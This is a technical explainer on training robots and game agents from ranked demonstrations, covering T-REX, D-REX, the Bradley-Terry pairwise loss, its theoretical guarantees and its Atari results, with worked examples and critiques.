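# Preferences over demonstrations as feedback for training robots and agents, compared with pairwise preference labels

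## Demonstrations, rankings and comparisons as feedback

Preferences over demonstrations are a form of feedback for training robots and other learning systems. A person or an automatic procedure ranks recorded attempts at a task from worst to best. An algorithm infers a numerical measure of success from the ranking, and the system then practises until it scores well on that measure. The approach belongs to imitation learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from examples of behaviour, and it uses mathematics from the statistics of paired comparisons. It is useful because people who perform a task badly can often still judge which of several attempts went better, and a system that learns from such judgements can end up better than every attempt it saw. Two methods from 2019 extended the approach to deep neural networks. Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation (T-REX)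 learns from demonstrations that are already ranked, and Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation (D-REX) produces the ranking itself by adding random actions to an imitation of the demonstrator.

### A clumsy operator and a robot arm

Suppose a person uses a joystick to make a robot arm lift a mug from a table onto a shelf. The joystick moves the arm along one axis at a time, so the arm rises, stops and then moves sideways, although a diagonal path would be quicker. The person makes three attempts. The first takes 60 seconds and the second takes 40, and the arm knocks the shelf once in each. The third takes 30 seconds and has no collisions.

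Each attempt is a *trajectory*, which is the sequence of states (here the positions of the arm and the mug at each moment), usually together with the action the operator commanded in each state. A *demonstration* is a trajectory that somebody gives the learner before training as an example of an attempt. A *policy* is the rule that the robot finally runs, and it gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for every state. A *reward* is a number attached to each state, or to each state and action, and the *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards. (Many papers weight later rewards a little less, but that doesn't affect anything below.) If the real aim is scored by subtracting one point per second and ten points per knock, the three attempts have *true returns* of −70, −50 and −30. The learner is never given the reward behind these returns, and the operator may be unable to write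 it down.

"Better than the demonstrator" can mean better than the average of the three attempts, which is −50, or better than the best attempt, which is −30. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019), which introduced D-REX, defines the two claims separately. A policy that places the mug cleanly in 35 seconds does better than the average demonstration but worse than the best one.

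### Why imitation tends to stop at the demonstrator's level

The most direct use of the three recordings is *behavioural cloning*, which is ordinary supervised learning. Each recorded moment becomes a training example, with the state as the input and the operator's action as the correct answer. Training adjusts a neural network to give the recorded actions as high a probability as possible. This objective doesn't measure whether an action was good, so the sideways slide and the swerve into the shelf both count as correct answers.

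A cloned policy therefore usually does about as well as the demonstrator does on average. It can do worse, because a small error can move the arm to a position the operator never visited, where the network has no examples, which leads to further errors. It can also do slightly better if the operator's mistakes are random tremors that cancel out over many examples. But the habit of climbing first and sliding afterwards won't cancel out, because it appears in all three recordings.

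*Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and finds, by trial and error, a policy with a high return. A reinforcement learner then trains a new policy on the inferred reward. This takes more work than cloning, but Brown (2020) argues in *Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a cloned policy may fail in new situations because the robot learns how the demonstrator acted but not why, whereas a reward can potentially carry over to a new task or a different robot body.

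Most inverse reinforcement learning methods assume that the demonstrator is close to optimal, and search for a reward under which hardly any policy could beat the demonstrations. For the mug recordings, this means a reward under which climbing and then sliding is about the best an arm can do. Such a reward might include a bonus for hovering at the point where the arm always stops to change direction. A reinforcement learner that optimises this reward well will reproduce the detour. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, the T-REX paper, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) describe this as looking for a reward that *justifies* the demonstrations. They grant that maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which expects some randomness in the demonstrator, copes with occasional slips. It still ties the result to the demonstrator's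 performance.

A reward of zero everywhere fits the demonstrations perfectly, because it makes every behaviour optimal, including all three attempts at the mug. It contains no information about the task, so inverse methods need some further principle to exclude it. A single statement that the third attempt was better than the first is enough to rule it out, because a zero reward gives both attempts the same return.

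### From a comparison to a reward

To train on such a statement, an algorithm needs a rule that links rewards to choices. The usual one is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952. Write $\hat{R}(A)$ for the predicted return of trajectory $A$, meaning the sum of the learned rewards over its states. The model then gives the probability that a judge prefers $B$ to $A$ as

$$P(B \succ A) = \frac{e^{\hat{R}(B)}}{e^{\hat{R}(A)} + e^{\hat{R}(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat{R}(B) - \hat{R}(A))}}$$

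With predicted returns of 1 for $A$ and 2 for $B$, the probability that $B$ is preferred is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 0.73. Equal returns give 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. The probability depends only on the gap, so returns of 101 and 102 also give 0.73, and no number of comparisons can determine the zero point of the reward scale. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) liken the model to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points between two players is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

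Training uses the formula to fit the reward network to choices the judge has already made. For each pair, the algorithm computes the predicted returns, finds the probability that the model gives to the judge's choice, and adjusts the network to raise that probability. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability, which in the example is 0.31 if the judge chose $B$ and 1.31 if the judge chose $A$. A choice to which the model gave a low probability therefore changes the network more. The judge never scores individual moments of the mug's journey, so the network has to learn how to divide the credit among states. It can do so because similar states recur in many trajectories, and those that appear mostly on the winning side of comparisons tend to end with higher rewards.

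Bradley-Terry assumes that the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the gap between two trajectories grows. This is doubtful for human judges, who sometimes press the wrong key however obvious the answer is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume a 10% chance that the judge answers at random. This lowers the 0.73 in the example to 0.71 and caps the probability at 0.95, which limits how much one careless answer about an obvious pair can distort the reward.

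### The same loss on different data

The formula applies to any two trajectories from any source, which has caused some confusion. T-REX and the method of Christiano and colleagues train their reward networks with the same kind of pairwise loss, but they require quite different work from people.

In the mug example, using *ranked demonstrations* means that someone ranks the operator's three recordings before training begins, and nobody has to watch the robot practise. The person ranking them doesn't have to be the operator. In the T-REX paper, Brown and colleagues accept any method of ranking, such as comparing pairs or rating each recording on a scale.

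*Online preference labels* are collected while the robot practises. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, a person sees two clips of the robot's recent behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls them equal or declines to compare them. Three processes run at the same time. The policy practises using the current reward estimate, the system selects pairs of clips from that practice for the person to compare, and the reward network trains on all the answers so far. The person's answers therefore affect how the robot behaves later and which clips the person is shown.

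A *noise-generated ranking* uses no human judgments. The algorithm trains a policy to imitate the operator, runs it with a growing share of random actions, and ranks the noisier runs lower. Brown and colleagues call these runs "automatically-ranked demonstrations", although the trained policy performs them rather than a demonstrator.

| Feedback | Whose behaviour | When the order arises | Who or what decides it |
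|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked demonstrations | The demonstrator's | Before the learner trains | Usually a person, though any source of an order will do |
| Online preference labels | The learner's own, in clips | Again and again during training | A person who watches the clips |
| Noise-generated ranking | That of a clone of the demonstrator, with random actions mixed in | After cloning, before reward learning | The amount of noise |

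In experiments, a program with access to the true reward often replaces the person in the first two rows. This makes tests cheap and repeatable, and also removes the errors human judges would make.

### Where the idea came from

Learning from comparisons of behaviour predates its use with deep networks. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag wanted to train robot swarms, where an expert can hardly act as one of the robots and usually does not know what each should do. The robot carries out a candidate policy, the expert ranks it against earlier ones, and a learning-to-rank algorithm estimates a policy's return from the rankings. The robot then uses this estimate to find its next candidate. The expert only has to know which behaviour comes closer to the goal. These rankings are online preference labels, because the expert judges the learner's own behaviour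 during training, although Akrour and colleagues write that the robot "demonstrates" its policies. *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, from the same 2011 conference, also began to combine preference learning with reinforcement learning.

Rankings of existing recordings appeared the following year, in research on conversation. Sugiyama, Meguro and Minami (2012), in *Dialog Control via Preference-learning based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used 1,260 conversations in which one person's job was to listen attentively to another, with scores from two outside raters on a seven-point scale. They kept only the order of the scores, reasoning that a harsh rater may give a 3 where a lenient one gives a 6, even when both agree on which conversation was better. For comparison, they ran maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which does not use ratings, on only the better conversations, 113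 of the 700 sequences in the training set. The preference method used all 700 and drew about 150,000 ordered pairs from them. It predicted the order of unseen conversations better than the rival methods did, but accuracy was limited by disagreement between the raters, which remained even when only the order was kept. They agreed on only 63% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. Since people seldom have very bad conversations, Sugiyama and colleagues also added randomly generated sequences with the lowest score, a forerunner of ranking by noise.

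Other methods learn from the numerical scores themselves. In *Distance Minimization for Reward Learning from Scored Trajectories* (Burchfiel, Tomasi and Parr, 2016) and *Score-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (El Asri, Geist and colleagues, 2016), an expert gives each finished trajectory one number, whatever its quality. If the reward is a weighted sum of state features, a trajectory's score is the same weighted sum of the features it has accumulated, and linear regression recovers the weights. The expert judges trajectories instead of demonstrating the task, so these methods assume near-optimal scoring rather than near-optimal demonstrations. Burchfiel and colleagues tested how coarse the scores could be, using a simulated expert and 30 random routes across a satellite image. With only five possible scores, the learned policy still averaged over 0.8 of the optimal value.

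El Asri and colleagues argue that scoring takes less work than comparing every pair and gives more information, since each score implicitly compares a trajectory with all the others. Twenty trajectories need 20 scores, but comparing every pair takes 190 comparisons. However, El Asri and colleagues' guarantees assume that scoring errors average out to zero around a true return. Sugiyama's two raters often gave marks as far apart as 2 and 6 to the same conversation, which suggests that this assumption can fail badly with real people. Ratings on a scale are still a convenient way to collect an order, as long as the algorithm does not rely on the distances between them.

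The preference methods of this period used rewards that were linear in hand-made features, and they were applied to small tasks. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues instead used deep networks for both the reward and the policy, and trained them on Atari games and simulated robots. They wanted to teach tasks that people cannot demonstrate but can recognise when done well, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a very non-human body. They found that in some domains people gave comparisons more easily than scores. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, but the person had to stay available throughout training because the learner produced the clips as it trained. T-REX used the same pairwise loss and also a deep reward network, but returned to recordings that somebody had ranked in advance.

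## Why a ranking can reveal more than the demonstrations alone

The T-REX paper gave experimental evidence that a policy trained on ranked demonstrations can beat all of them, but it had no theory of when to expect this. In the D-REX paper, published later in 2019, Brown and colleagues prove a condition under which a learned reward is accurate enough for a policy trained on it to beat the demonstrator. They also argue that rankings make a learned reward more accurate, but the paper does not combine the two into a guarantee for a real set of ranked demonstrations.

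### How accurate the reward has to be

The theory treats the learned reward as a weighted sum of *features*, numbers that describe a state. For the robot arm, one feature might be 1 when the arm touches the shelf and 0 otherwise. The features can also be the outputs of a neural network's second-to-last layer, so assuming a weighted sum is less restrictive than it looks. If $\phi(s)$ is the list of features in state $s$ and $w$ is the list of weights, the learned reward is $\hat{R}(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$. The expected return of a policy $\pi$ is $w \cdot \Phi_\pi$, where the *feature counts* $\Phi_\pi$ are the expected totals of each feature over a run.

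Discounting matters here, although it made no difference earlier. A reward that arrives $t$ steps into a run is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. A reward of 1 at every step of an endless run therefore adds up to a finite total, $1/(1-\gamma)$.

Theorem 1 of the D-REX paper guarantees that the learned policy has a higher true return than the average demonstration if

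$$J(\pi^*) - J(\mathcal{D}) > \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2e}{1-\gamma}$$

The left side is the demonstrator's shortfall, which is the true return of the best possible policy minus the average true return of the demonstrations. On the right, $e$ is the learned reward's largest error in any state, and $\epsilon_\Phi$ is the largest difference in any one feature count between the learned policy and the best possible policy. The theorem also requires the absolute values of the weights to sum to at most 1.

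The proof bounds how far the learned policy can fall below the best one. The true reward equals the learned reward plus an error, so the gap between the two policies has two parts. The first is the difference in their feature counts multiplied by the weights, which is at most $\epsilon_\Phi$ because the weights are small. The second is the difference in their total discounted errors. If $e$ is the largest error in absolute value, each policy's total lies between $-e/(1-\gamma)$ and $+e/(1-\gamma)$, so the two totals differ by at most $2e/(1-\gamma)$. If the demonstrations fall short of the optimum by more than the sum of these two bounds, the learned policy must beat them.

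With an error of 0.01, the second term is 0.2 at a discount of 0.9 and 2.0 at a discount of 0.99. The largest possible return also grows tenfold. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, it is 10 at a discount of 0.9 and 100 at 0.99, so the error term is 2% of it in both cases. Suppose the discount is 0.9, with the same error, $\epsilon_\Phi$ is 0.1 and the average demonstration falls short of the optimum by 0.5. The learned policy is then at most 0.3 below the optimum, so it beats the average demonstration by at least 0.2. The same argument applies to the best demonstration if its return replaces the average on the left side.

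The feature term makes the condition stricter than necessary. Two equally good routes to the shelf can pass through quite different states, making $\epsilon_\Phi$ large even when the learned policy is perfect. A small change to the proof avoids this. If the learned policy is optimal for the learned reward, no other policy scores higher on that reward, so the weighted difference in feature counts can be dropped, leaving only $2e/(1-\gamma)$.

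A more serious limitation is that nobody can check the condition without knowing the true reward, because both the shortfall and the error are defined by it. The error is also the largest over all states, including states that no demonstration visited. A worse demonstrator makes the condition easier to meet only if the reward error stays fixed, and worse demonstrations may well increase that error. Theorem 1 applies to a reward from any source, so support for rankings in particular has to come from other results.

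### What an expert's behaviour can hide

Proposition 1 of the D-REX paper uses an example with three actions, illustrated here with a mug. Action $a$ puts the mug on the shelf and has a true reward of 1, action $b$ drops it on the floor and has a reward of −100, and action $c$ leaves it on the table and has a reward of 0. An expert always chooses $a$. Inverse reinforcement learning might infer a reward of 1 for the shelf and 0 for both other outcomes, since this also makes $a$ the best choice.

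Now take two worse policies. Policy 1 always chooses $b$ and policy 2 always chooses $c$. Policy 2 is far better under the true reward, but the inferred reward gives them the same return. If somebody ranks the three outcomes as $a$ over $c$ over $b$, every reward that fits the ranking must put the table above the floor. (The printed proof swaps the labels of the two worse policies partway through, but this is the order that the true rewards require.)

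The missing detail makes no difference as long as $a$ works, but Brown and colleagues point out that it matters when the environment changes. If the shelf collapses and $a$ now drops the mug on the floor, the inferred reward is 0 for all three actions, so it gives the robot no reason to leave the mug on the table.

The proposition comes from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts* (Castro, Li and Zhang, 2019), which a conference rejected in 2011 and Castro put online eight years later. The paper includes a larger example, a room of 16 by 16 cells where even rows are better than odd ones, although the optimal policy does not show this. Castro and colleagues gave their method four policies, ranked from the optimal one down to one that follows odd rows in the wrong direction. The method recovered the preference for even rows, and its policies did at least 20% better than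 those of a standard inverse reinforcement learning method given only the expert. This is weak evidence, since it comes from one small grid with hand-made policies, and Castro writes that he would not submit the paper for review in that form.

In both examples, part of the ranking method's advantage comes from having more data, because it is trained on the failures as well as the expert demonstrations. But the ranking makes the failures usable, since a method that assumes near-optimal behaviour would treat a recording of a dropped mug as an example to follow.

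### How much the data leave open

Brown and colleagues measure what a learner still does not know by its *reward ambiguity*, the volume of the set of weight vectors $w$ that fit the data. They limit the vectors' length to 1 to keep the volume finite. If trajectory $A$ is better than trajectory $B$, the weights must satisfy $w \cdot (\Phi_A - \Phi_B) \geq 0$. This *half-space constraint* cuts the space of weights in half through the origin and keeps one side.

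With two features the weights are arrows on a flat page, and since doubling a reward does not change which policy is best, only the arrow's direction matters. Suppose three policies have feature counts $A = (3,2)$, $B = (2,3)$ and $C = (1,1)$, and the true order is $A$ over $B$ over $C$. If the learner knows only that $A$ is best, it has two constraints:

- $A$ over $B$ requires $w_1 - w_2 \geq 0$.
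- $A$ over $C$ requires $2w_1 + w_2 \geq 0$.

Together they leave a wedge of 108 degrees. The full ranking also puts $B$ above $C$, which requires $w_1 + 2w_2 \geq 0$ and narrows the wedge to 72 degrees. This excludes, for example, the weights $(1,-1)$, which make $A$ the best of the three but put $C$ above $B$.

Proposition 2 generalises this by proving that a total ranking of all policies leaves no more ambiguity about the weights than the optimal policy does. The ranking includes every comparison between the best policy and the others, plus further comparisons, so the set of weights that fit it can't be larger. The set can be the same size, though, so a ranking doesn't always leave less ambiguity. If the feature counts were $(3,2)$, $(2,2)$ and $(1,2)$, the policies would differ only in the first feature, and knowing the best one would already give the order of the rest.

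The proposition also compares an optimal policy with a ranking of every policy, and a robot's owner rarely has either. A few flawed demonstrations are more realistic. Suppose the learner sees demonstrations of only $B$ and $C$. An inverse method that assumes $B$ is optimal will look for weights that rank $B$ above both $A$ and $C$. The table gives the weight directions that remain in each case, as angles from the first feature's axis.

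| What the learner assumes | Directions that fit | Width | Contains the true weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ is best | −63° to 45° | 108° | Yes |
| $A$ over $B$ over $C$ | −27° to 45° | 72° | Yes |
| $B$ is best (false) | 45° to 153° | 108° | No |
| $B$ over $C$ | −27° to 153° | 180° | Yes |

The single comparison leaves more ambiguity than the false assumption does, but it doesn't rule out the true reward. I think this is a better argument for ranking flawed demonstrations than Proposition 2 is, because low ambiguity doesn't help if the remaining rewards are all wrong.

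### How fast comparisons narrow the possibilities

Corollary 1 concerns the number of comparisons. To remove $x$% of the ambiguity, it is enough to have

$$k = \log_2 \frac{1}{1 - x/100}$$

random half-space constraints. For 99% this gives 6.6, or about seven constraints, and for 99.9% it gives ten. The formula follows from an assumption that each constraint halves what remains. Brown and colleagues get there by supposing that the constraints are drawn at random from all true comparisons, that the correct rewards take up a tiny part of the space, and that the wrong ones are spread evenly over the constraints that would eliminate them.

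The first cut removes half of the space, but later cuts need not halve what remains. If cuts are equally likely to fall in any direction, the chance that a cut eliminates a wrong weight vector is the angle between that vector and the true one divided by 180 degrees, so vectors close to the true one tend to remain. With two features, $k$ random cuts leave on average $1/(k+1)$ of all directions, so seven cuts leave 12.5% and 99 cuts leave 1%.

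With many features, the halving assumption is more accurate, but removing 99% of the ambiguity improves the learned reward less. In a space of 100 features, nearly all directions are close to 90 degrees from the true one, so each cut removes about half of them. Seven cuts remove about 99% of the directions, but those that survive are still about 87 degrees from the true one on average. A reward picked at random from the survivors would order a new random pair correctly only about 51% of the time. Volume is therefore a poor measure of how good the learned reward is, and no result in the paper converts a reduction in volume into the small worst-case error that Theorem 1 requires.

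Real rankings also contain fewer constraints than they seem to. Twelve demonstrations form 66 pairs, but an error-free ranking of them has at most 11 non-redundant comparisons, one for each pair of neighbours, because the rest follow by transitivity. In the two-feature example, $A$ over $C$ added nothing once the learner had $A$ over $B$ and $B$ over $C$. *On the Sample Complexity of Rank Regression from Pairwise Comparisons* (2021) notes a related statistical problem, that comparisons drawn from a shared set of items are not independent samples, and proves a guarantee that allows for this.

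Demonstrations are not random draws either. The ranking of the three attempts at the mug fits the true reward, which subtracts one point per second and ten per knock. It also fits a reward that subtracts one point per second and *adds* five per knock, with returns of −55, −35 and −30. The best attempt was both the fastest and the cleanest, so its rank doesn't show whether speed or care made it better. Another recording, slow but without a knock, could rule out the second reward if it ranked above a faster attempt with one. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that sampling random constraints is infeasible in practice, and D-REX adds noise to a cloned policy partly to get more varied trajectories.

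### What unlimited data would identify

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows what several kinds of feedback would leave unknown even with infinite data. One of its results supports rankings more strongly than Proposition 2 does.

Suppose that letting go of the mug leaves it upright half the time and on its side half the time. An expert's decision to let go depends only on the average reward of the two outcomes. Rewards of 10 and 0 lead to the same behaviour as rewards of 5 and 5, so no number of demonstrations can distinguish them, but a judge who compares recordings of the two outcomes can. The difference matters if a new gripper changes the odds. Skalse and colleagues prove that when a reward can depend on an action's outcome, a reward inferred from behaviour may be essentially unconstrained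 wherever a new environment works differently from the original.

A judge who makes mistakes can provide more information than a perfect one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, mistakes become rarer as the gap between two trajectories' returns grows, so the frequency of mistakes indicates the size of the gap. A perfect judge always picks the better trajectory, which reveals only the order. Estimating the gap this way requires many repeated judgements of each pair and mistakes that follow the model exactly, and neither is likely with people.

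A single ranking of demonstrations is closer to the perfect judge, since it usually contains one verdict per pair. But it doesn't show how much better one demonstration is than another, which matters when actions have uncertain results. In the three-action example, learned rewards of 10 for the shelf, 1 for the table and 0 for the floor fit the ranking. Under these rewards, a risky move that puts the mug on the shelf half the time and on the floor otherwise is worth 5, more than the 1 for leaving it on the table, but the move's true value is −49.5. Skalse and colleagues single out error-free comparisons for this reason. Most other kinds of data they study are enough to find an optimal policy in the environment where the data came from, but an order alone can fail if that environment involves chance.

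A ranking omits the sizes of the reward gaps between demonstrations, and training with the Bradley-Terry formula does not supply them. If a reward function puts every pair in the right order, doubling it raises the probability of every recorded choice, so no scale fits the data best. Limits on the network or on the length of training then partly determine the gaps.

The length of the recordings also matters. Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length would identify the reward of every possible step. Comparisons of whole trajectories leave one more ambiguity because they can't detect *potential shaping*, which adds a bonus for entering a state and subtracts it, adjusted for discounting, on leaving. Shaping changes the total reward of every complete trajectory from the same start by the same amount, so it can't affect their order. It doesn't change the optimal policy either, so this ambiguity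 is much less worrying than the missing sizes.

### Correct comparisons and a wrong reward

With finite data, the learned reward can depend on which pairs are compared. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which every comparison is correct but the T-REX loss still selects the wrong reward. There are three actions, and only the first has any value under the true reward. A good demonstrator always takes the first action, and a bad one always takes the third. Two mediocre demonstrators nearly always take the second, but take the first in, say, 5% of cases. The data contain three comparisons, which rank the good demonstrator and each mediocre one above the bad one.

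The rewards in this example cannot be negative and must add up to 1. Putting all the reward on the first action, which is correct, gives a total loss of 1.65. Putting it all on the second gives a loss of 1.35, because this fits two comparisons well and the third no better than chance. Training therefore assigns all the reward to the second action, and the resulting policy never takes the first, which is the only one worth taking.

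The example leaves out the comparisons between the good demonstrator and the mediocre ones. Adding both moves all the reward to the first action, so the example shows the risk of using an incomplete set of pairs, not that a complete ranking would fail here. This fits a more general result, which *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) credits to Pukdee and colleagues, that the number of comparisons a learner needs depends on the margin between the items and on how well the comparisons connect them. Close pairs need more data because a small error in the reward can reverse them.

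Kim and colleagues also object that the theory behind T-REX and D-REX guarantees better performance but not recovery of the rewards under which the best policy is optimal. They replace the ranking with a bound on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal, and keep every reward consistent with all the bounds. A new demonstrator narrows this set exactly when, under some remaining reward, that demonstrator would fall further short of optimal than their bound allows. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) had already found that adding imperfect experts can shrink the set considerably, but it assumed that an optimal expert was also available.

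Bounds can help when demonstrations have no clear order to rank them by. In one experiment, Kim and colleagues used a grid with 20 shortcuts and demonstrators who each knew a different one. No demonstrator was clearly better than the others, so there was no strict order to learn from. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the best policy's shortfall under the learned reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043, where zero means the learned reward makes that policy optimal. A maximum-entropy method stayed at about 0.55. Kim and colleagues left ranking methods out of the experiment, and write that these performed worse and need an order that the data lacked. Their own method needs the bounds, which a user may not know either. They suggest starting with loose bounds and tightening them while watching performance on validation data.

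## Learning a reward from ranked demonstrations

T-REX first fits a reward network to the ranking, which doesn't require running the robot or game, and then trains a policy by reinforcement learning on the finished reward. It uses only the states in each recording, so it can learn from recordings without logged actions, such as videos.

### From ranked recordings to a policy

The input is a set of demonstrations in order from worst to best. Training the reward network repeats four steps:

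1. Pick two demonstrations at random and cut a clip from each, both of the same length.
2. Run the network on every state in the two clips. It gives one number per state, which is its estimate of the reward there.
3. Add up the numbers in each clip to get two predicted returns.
4. Compute the loss for the pair and adjust the network's weights to reduce it.

The loss that Brown and colleagues use is the Bradley-Terry penalty applied to clips. If $\tau_i \prec \tau_j$ means that demonstration $j$ ranks above demonstration $i$, $\tilde\tau$ is a clip cut from $\tau$, and $\hat{r}_\theta(s)$ is the output of a network with weights $\theta$ in state $s$, the loss is

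$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{\tau_i \prec \tau_j} \log \frac{\exp \sum_{s \in \tilde\tau_j} \hat{r}_\theta(s)}{\exp \sum_{s \in \tilde\tau_i} \hat{r}_\theta(s) + \exp \sum_{s \in \tilde\tau_j} \hat{r}_\theta(s)}$$

This is the ordinary cross-entropy loss for a binary classifier that predicts which of two clips came from the better demonstration.

Suppose each clip has only three states. The network assigns rewards of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 to the states in the worse clip, for a return of 1, and 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 to those in the better clip, for a return of 2. These returns are the same as in the earlier example, so the fraction is again 0.73 and the loss 0.31. If the returns were swapped, the fraction would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31.

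The slope of the loss with respect to any one state's score has a size of 1 minus the fraction. For the correctly ordered pair, training therefore pushes every score in the better clip up with a strength of 0.27 and every score in the worse clip down with the same strength. For the wrongly ordered pair, the strength is 0.73. All the states in a clip get the same push, including those that had nothing to do with its quality.

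After training, T-REX freezes the network and uses it as the reward for *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) criticises T-REX and D-REX for keeping the reward fixed, because a policy in training can reach states that no demonstration contains, where the reward may be wrong. The paper's own method keeps updating its scoring model with new data during reinforcement learning. The advantage of T-REX's fixed reward is that it needs no supervision after the demonstrations are ranked.

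### Clips with the wrong label

A ranking of twelve demonstrations gives only 66 pairs, which is very little data for a deep network. Cutting clips from the demonstrations turns these pairs into thousands of training examples. Brown and colleagues used 5,000 pairs of 50-step clips for simulated robots, and 6,000 pairs of clips with 50 to 100 observations each for most Atari games. But each pair of clips gets its label from the ranking of the full demonstrations, so the label is wrong whenever a dull moment from a good game is paired with an exciting one from a bad game.

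Wrong labels on some clip pairs need not ruin the learned reward. Suppose each clip from Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball to break bricks, contains either one broken brick or none. A brick breaks in 40% of the clips from the better of two games and 20% of the clips from the worse one. If one clip is drawn at random from each game, 32% of pairs have a broken brick only in the better game's clip (0.4 × 0.8), and 12% have one only in the worse game's clip (0.2 × 0.6). The other pairs are ties. More than a quarter of the pairs that differ therefore have the wrong label. If a clip without a broken brick gets a return of 0, the loss is lowest when the reward for breaking a brick is $\ln(32/12)$, or about 0.98. The wrong labels make this reward smaller, but it stays positive as long as broken bricks are more common in the better game's clips.

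Random clips are much less informative if the player broke bricks at the same rate in both games and the better game only lasted longer. Clips from the two games would then look alike, and the network could learn nothing from the number of bricks broken. Brown and colleagues partly addressed this by restricting when clips could start. For every Atari game except Enduro, they first picked a clip from the worse game, then picked one from the better game that started at the same time step or later. They found that this worked better than unrestricted clips. They suggest this is because it avoids comparing a late part of a bad game with an early part of a good one, and because it encourages rewards that rise as the player makes progress.

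Under this rule, a reward that simply increased with elapsed time would order every training pair correctly, except for ties between clips that start together. The network isn't given the elapsed time, but it can often distinguish early frames from late ones by what is on the screen. In Breakout this is fairly harmless, because late frames have fewer bricks and the aim is to break bricks. In a game where time can pass without progress, the same shortcut would give a misleading reward.

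In Enduro, a racing game, the policy trained with short clips didn't score a single point, so for this game Brown and colleagues instead compared 2,000 pairs of nearly complete games, keeping only every third to sixth frame to shorten them. Clip length can therefore decide whether the method works, and a user without access to the true score would have trouble noticing a bad choice.

### What the network sees and what the policy gets

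Most Atari games display the score, so a reward network trained on the full screen might learn to recognise, say, how many digits the score has, and nothing about how to play. Brown and colleagues therefore covered the score and the number of remaining lives in every game. They also covered other indicators of progress, such as the car's race position in Enduro and the submarine's oxygen meter in Seaquest. This makes the test fairer, but someone had to inspect each game and decide what to hide.

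For Atari, they passed the network's output through a *sigmoid function*, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, before giving it to PPO. This keeps large differences in reward size from disrupting training. It also makes every reward positive, even in states the network scored as bad, so the policy can raise its return by making the game last longer.

For the robots, Brown and colleagues trained five networks on different random pairs, divided each network's output by its standard deviation so that none dominated, and averaged the results. They did this to prevent overfitting, since a chance error in one network is unlikely to appear in all five. They also kept the simulator's standard penalty for using large forces, so the robots' reward was not entirely learned, but they checked that the penalty alone did not make a robot move forward.

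### Results on eight Atari games

Brown and colleagues generated the Atari demonstrations with a PPO agent rather than collecting them from people. They trained the agent on the game score, saved a copy at regular intervals, and recorded one full game from each of 12 copies. They then ranked the games by score and trained the reward network on the games and their order, without the scores.

T-REX was compared with two imitation methods. *Behavioural cloning from observation* (BCO) infers the missing actions from the changes between states and then clones them. *Generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL) trains a second network to tell the policy's behaviour from the demonstrator's, and trains the policy to make the two hard to distinguish. BCO was given the same demonstrations as T-REX. GAIL worked badly with poor demonstrations, so it was given ten games from the copy that had produced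 the best demonstration, including the actions taken in those games.

| Game | T-REX | Best demonstration | Average demonstration | GAIL | BCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 32,345.8 | 800 | 627 | 0 | 150 |
| Enduro | 586.8 | 84 | 39.8 | 0.28 | 8 |
| Breakout | 221.3 | 32 | 14.5 | 0.28 | 13 |
| Beam Rider | 3,335.7 | 1,332 | 686.0 | 355.5 | 568 |
| Space Invaders | 1,032.5 | 600 | 332.9 | 370.2 | 88 |
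| Seaquest | 747.3 | 600 | 373.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | −2.0 | −6 | −15.6 | −21 | −21 |
| Hero | 0 | 13,235 | 6,742.0 | 0 | 2,167 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games, and more than doubled its score in four. Scores rose about sevenfold in Breakout and Enduro and by a quarter in Seaquest, while the Pong policy still lost its matches on average. Brown and colleagues claimed in their conference abstract that T-REX can beat the best demonstration by more than an order of magnitude. Only Q*bert shows a gain that large in this table, and there the policy found a repeatable way to score that appeared in none of the demonstrations. The full paper's claim of "often more than twice" fits the results better.

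Comparing scores with the demonstrations is a better test than comparing them with the imitation methods, because a method can beat BCO and GAIL without being good. BCO did worse than the average demonstration in every game, and GAIL beat the average only in Space Invaders. Both scored −21 in Pong, the lowest possible score. Given the positive rewards and the timing rule, a policy trained only to stay alive would have been another useful baseline, but Brown and colleagues did not report one for Atari in this paper.

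The demonstrations are also easy to beat, because most came from an agent early in its training. The theorem in the previous section implies that when a demonstrator is further from optimal, the learned reward can contain larger errors and still produce a policy that outperforms the demonstrator. The results therefore show that T-REX can improve greatly on weak play, but not how much it would improve on good play.

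Each score in the table is the average of 30 games played by the agent from the best of three training runs. If results across runs are normally distributed, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. This selection is unlikely to explain a sevenfold gain in Breakout, but it could matter for the small gains in Seaquest and Pong. Identifying the best run also requires the true score, which someone who needed to learn a reward would not have.

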